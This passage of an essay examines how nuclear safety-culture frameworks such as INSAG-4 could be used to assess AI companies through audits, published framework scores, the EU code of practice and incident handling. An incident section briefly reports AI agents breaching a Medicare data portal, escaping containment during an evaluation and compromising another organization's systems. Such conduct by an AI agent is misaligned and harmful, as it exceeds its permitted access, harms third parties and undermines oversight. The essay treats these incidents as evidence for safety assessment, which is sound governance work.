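Hendrycks and colleagues combine this advice with a gloomier theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents in complex systems are normal because nobody can foresee how all the parts will interact. They conclude that developers should concentrate on preventing accidents from growing into catastrophes. Yet their ideal scenario has few notable small failures, which they take as a sign of a strong safety culture. From outside, a company with few failures may look the same as one where people don't report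 them. This is why Manheim and colleagues later told auditors to be suspicious of a company with no record of failures.

To stop accidents from spreading, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommend several layers of defense, so that one layer can make up for the weaknesses of another. The layers include safety culture, red-teaming, information security and systems that detect unusual behavior. If Manheim is right that most other safety measures depend on culture, treating it as one layer among others understates its importance, because a poor culture would weaken all the layers at once.

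They also warn about "safetywashing", where a company exaggerates its commitment to safety or presents ordinary improvements in capability as safety work. INSAG had expected a milder version of this from nuclear companies that thought they were already doing everything right.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out several practical parts of INSAG-4, including how a company should reward or discipline its staff. The NRC had already left this topic out of its nine traits, although it warned elsewhere in its notice that some bonus schemes could work against safe decisions. A company could therefore adopt all of Hendrycks and colleagues' advice on attitudes and still pay its managers for releasing models quickly.

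Training and strict adherence to procedure are missing too, even though the NRC's list has traits on learning and on the control of work. Chernobyl suggests that both matter, because the operators had not been taught why the number of rods was important, and they improvised when the test went wrong. INSAG wrote that if a test procedure proves unworkable, staff should stop and follow a planned process for evaluating any change. This rule would suit an AI developer that trains a harmful model to study it. Hendrycks and colleagues want strict safety procedures for such experiments but don't specify what staff should do when a procedure fails.

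Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside have no equivalent of INSAG-4's appendix of questions either, so a board that wanted to find out whether its staff had a questioning attitude would have to write its own. They do want companies to show that their plans are safe before going ahead, and to provide "demonstrations that the procedures used to make future company decisions are sound".

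## Checking for safety culture in an AI company

Judging whether an AI company has a safety culture requires what INSAG-4 called tangible evidence, such as records, past decisions and staff interviews. Several writers on AI have proposed ways to find this evidence, and one group has published scores.

### Borrowing the nuclear review mission

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI company should have to show a regulator that its work keeps certain risks below limits the regulator has set. Their illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. Most of the evidence they discuss is technical, such as tests of a model's behavior, but they also want evidence about information security, emergency planning and safety culture.

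To assess safety culture, Wasil and colleagues draw on the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART). In these teams, international experts visit a nuclear plant, watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and study the plant's past decisions. They assess, among other things, how committed the leaders are to safety, whether employees understand the risks, and what resources safety gets. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI company could either provide evidence of its safety culture or get a high enough score from independent assessors.

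A visit of this kind suits INSAG-4's approach, because the visitors can compare what managers tell them with what they see. But requiring a score changes the purpose of the visit. The IAEA sends a team when a country invites one, and the team gives recommendations and examples of good practice rather than a pass mark. A plant manager who has asked for advice has some reason to be frank, while an AI company that needs a high score before it can release a model has a reason to rehearse for the visit. The source that Wasil and colleagues cite, the IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-Assessments* (2016), is even less like an exam, because it is a guide for organizations that want to examine themselves.

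The proposals also don't explain how evidence about culture would count toward a probability limit such as 1 in 100,000. Even at American nuclear plants, survey scores for culture were only modestly linked to the plants' records. Evidence about culture could make a regulator more or less willing to trust a company's other evidence, but the regulator can't derive a probability from it.

Scholefield and colleagues propose including a check on safety culture in a treaty. Like Wasil and colleagues, they quote the IAEA's recent definition of safety culture rather than the 1991 wording.

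Under the treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose, countries would agree on a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Developers above it would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. Accredited private firms could carry out the governance audit, which would assess whether the company had adequate risk management procedures and a safety culture. If a public AI safety institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues don't call for a pause when a company has a poor safety culture, though they expect audits to put some pressure on developers by making their practices more transparent. A company with a poor culture could therefore continue developing models as long as they passed their tests, and Scholefield and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how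 to make those tests comprehensive.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes more specifically what an auditor would do, at four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system and take most of what the company tells them at face value. At the next level, they also interview staff in several departments to find out how people make decisions in practice. A safety culture assessment across the whole company appears only at the third level, where the lead auditor stays for several years and can read internal communications about safety. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be feasible by early 2027 if large investments began soon, and could cost several million dollars a year. The paper also mentions a scale of safety cultures, drawn from other safety research and not from INSAG-4, that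 runs from pathological through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive to generative.

Brundage and colleagues value information about governance partly because it helps an auditor judge how far to trust everything else. If staff mention in interviews that people cut corners in some area, the auditor knows to look harder there. This seems a better use of evidence about culture than a score, since nobody has to turn attitudes into a number.

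### Scoring what companies have written

Few outsiders have that kind of access, so most have to judge a company by what it publishes. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, read the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies and graded each against 65 criteria. On each criterion, a company got 0% if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on governance, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

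Three of the criteria concern culture, and they have equal weight. "Tone from the top" means language that makes clear the company is strongly committed to managing risk. "Risk culture" means a commitment to build a risk culture, or components of one such as training and safety drills. "Speak-up culture" means clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to let employees raise problems.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
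|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
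| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Most companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest because its framework mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's high score for speaking up warrants a little caution.

Anthropic's three scores average about 63%, but they differ widely. The 90% is based on detailed promises. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop people from raising safety concerns in public, like the one that silenced the chief risk officer in Hendrycks and colleagues' story. The 50% for risk culture is based on something much narrower,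 mandatory training in information security. An employee could learn to spot phishing emails without ever asking what a new model might do. The 63% is also out of date because it describes Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI's revised paper mentions the new version but doesn't score it.

A larger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. xAI has the second-highest average for culture, yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also records that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's testing and limits, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with good habits but a terse framework will score badly. In INSAG-4's terms, SaferAI has graded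 the policy statement, which is one part of what management has to provide. That statement can't show whether managers act on it, or whether anyone stops to think before starting a risky task.

Culture also has little weight in the overall score. It makes up 10% of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total, so a company that went from 0% to 100% on culture would gain only 2.5 percentage points. If Manheim is right that most other safety measures depend on culture, this weight is far too low. But a framework contains so little evidence about a company's culture that giving culture more weight might make the total less accurate.

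Written commitments still have some force. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law could make promises about whistleblowers more meaningful, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### The EU's signs of a healthy risk culture

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks about conduct as well as promises. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security includes a measure on promoting a healthy risk culture. The measure gives examples of signs that a company has one:

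- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about serious risks.
- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
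- The company reminds workers every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers, and doesn't retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities.

Several of these signs are close to those in INSAG-4. INSAG asks research organizations about routes of appeal, which is nearly the same test as whether staff use the reporting channels. The sign about incentives brings back a topic that Hendrycks and colleagues had dropped. Reports and survey answers from staff are also harder to produce on demand than a well-written policy. But an assessor learns little from a survey if nearly everyone gives the same answer, as American nuclear staff did about raising concerns.

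The code deals with the work itself in much less detail. Its signs are mostly about speaking up, and none of them covers technical training, following procedures, or stopping when a task doesn't go to plan. A company could show every sign on the list and still employ engineers who never ask themselves INSAG's eleven questions. The code's standard is also weaker, because it calls for the people responsible for serious risks to take a reasoned and balanced approach to them, whereas INSAG wanted safety to be an overriding priority. The signs are only examples, so a company can choose which ones to show.

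### Evidence from an incident

How a company handles incidents is also evidence of its safety culture. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

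Applying INSAG-4 to these few facts is only an illustration, because a real assessor would need OpenAI's internal records. Two of INSAG-4's eleven questions for individuals are relevant to the start of the task: "What can go wrong?" and "What do I do if a fault occurs?" An assessor would ask whether anyone had considered that the agent might get into other people's systems, and whether staff knew whom to call if it did.

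The delay is relevant to a question in INSAG-4's appendix about whether a plant sends its required reports to the regulator on time. A gap of about three months looks bad, but its implications for safety culture depend on the reason. If nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach until September, the weakness was in monitoring. If an employee noticed in June and told a manager who did nothing, communication failed, and INSAG's question about routes of appeal applies. If senior managers knew and decided to wait, the problem was their priorities. Logs and emails could show which happened. The comparison with a nuclear plant is imperfect, because INSAG's question assumes a regulator that has told the plant what to report, while the Australian government was the injured party here.

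The 19 published cases are ambiguous evidence of OpenAI's safety culture. Publishing them counts in OpenAI's favor, since INSAG and Manheim and colleagues would both rather see recorded failures than none, but at least 19 things also went wrong. An assessor would learn more from what OpenAI changed after each one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report on a July incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organization's live systems. This happened the month after the Medicare breach, so an assessor would want to ask what, if anything, the people running the July evaluation had learned from that breach.

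### How checking goes wrong

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns against treating culture as something to install. A company that does this will tend to install whatever the assessor is looking for. The paper borrows the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for documentation that companies produce but don't use to make decisions. Appointing an official critic can become a similar ritual. Experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when the dissent isn't authentic or when colleagues see it as a formality, so an auditor who records that a company has a designated critic may be recording something that makes almost no difference.

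Silicon Valley Bank is an example from the same paper. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and set off the run that destroyed it. If an assessor had asked whether the bank ran stress tests, the truthful answer would have been yes. The assessor would have had more chance of exposing the problem by using INSAG-4's better questions, which call for examples of findings that changed something.

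*Unsafe at any AUC* also gives the more hopeful example of site reliability engineering, a discipline at large internet companies in which leaders agree in advance how much downtime a service can have. When the service uses up its allowance, the company postpones launches of new features. Leaders can often override the rule, but they face consequences for doing so and have to hold a review afterwards. An assessor could count how often the company postponed launches and how often leaders overrode the rule, which would be good tangible evidence. However, reliability usually helps the business. Where safety doesn't, the paper argues that leaders may need outside pressure before they will commit to a rule like this.

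Barkett and colleagues worry about a company whose safety processes are genuine. They use the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from safety norms because nothing terrible happens. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had seen and documented erosion in the shuttle's O-ring seals, and each flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve. An assessor looking for tangible evidence at NASA would have found records of unusual results and, on the night before the launch, engineers who argued against it. The weak point was the judgement of how significant the erosion was, and INSAG's definition depends on that kind of judgement.

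Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 to argue that internal culture isn't enough. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. They argue that AI developers are in a similar position because the developers define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff who can halt a release without being overruled by the managers trying to ship it, written replies to safety objections, and outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer for money or access.

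Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their argument. They chose three disasters, so their cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends badly. The signs they see in AI, such as safety researchers resigning and companies rewriting their policies, could also come from organizations that are learning. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest normalization.

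SaferAI's researchers have collected some material for this test. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have its safeguards tested externally, without a clear justification. Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, but the company published a long explanation. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, but it doesn't show which process was at work, because a company under competitive pressure can also explain itself well.

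### INSAG-4's partial answers

INSAG-4 offers some protection against these failures. It recommends self-examination, which is inexpensive and can reveal problems that managers don't know about, but is much less useful when managers don't want to know. It also recommends outside reviewers, who are more likely to notice an odd practice that insiders have gotten used to, though on a short visit they depend heavily on what the company shows them.

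A strong regulator, which INSAG also wanted, can insist on seeing more, but the FAA's experience shows that a regulator can come to rely on the company it oversees. INSAG-4 partly addresses this because its appendix includes questions for governments and regulators as well as for plants.

It is less clear who would fill this role for AI. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems by building them, so the expertise stays mostly inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind each year. This is a serious problem for judging models, but a smaller one for judging culture. An inspector doesn't need to understand a model's inner workings to ask how long a warning took to reach someone who could act on it, or when the company last delayed a release for safety reasons. The inspector does need access to the records and the freedom to publish what they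 show. None of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.
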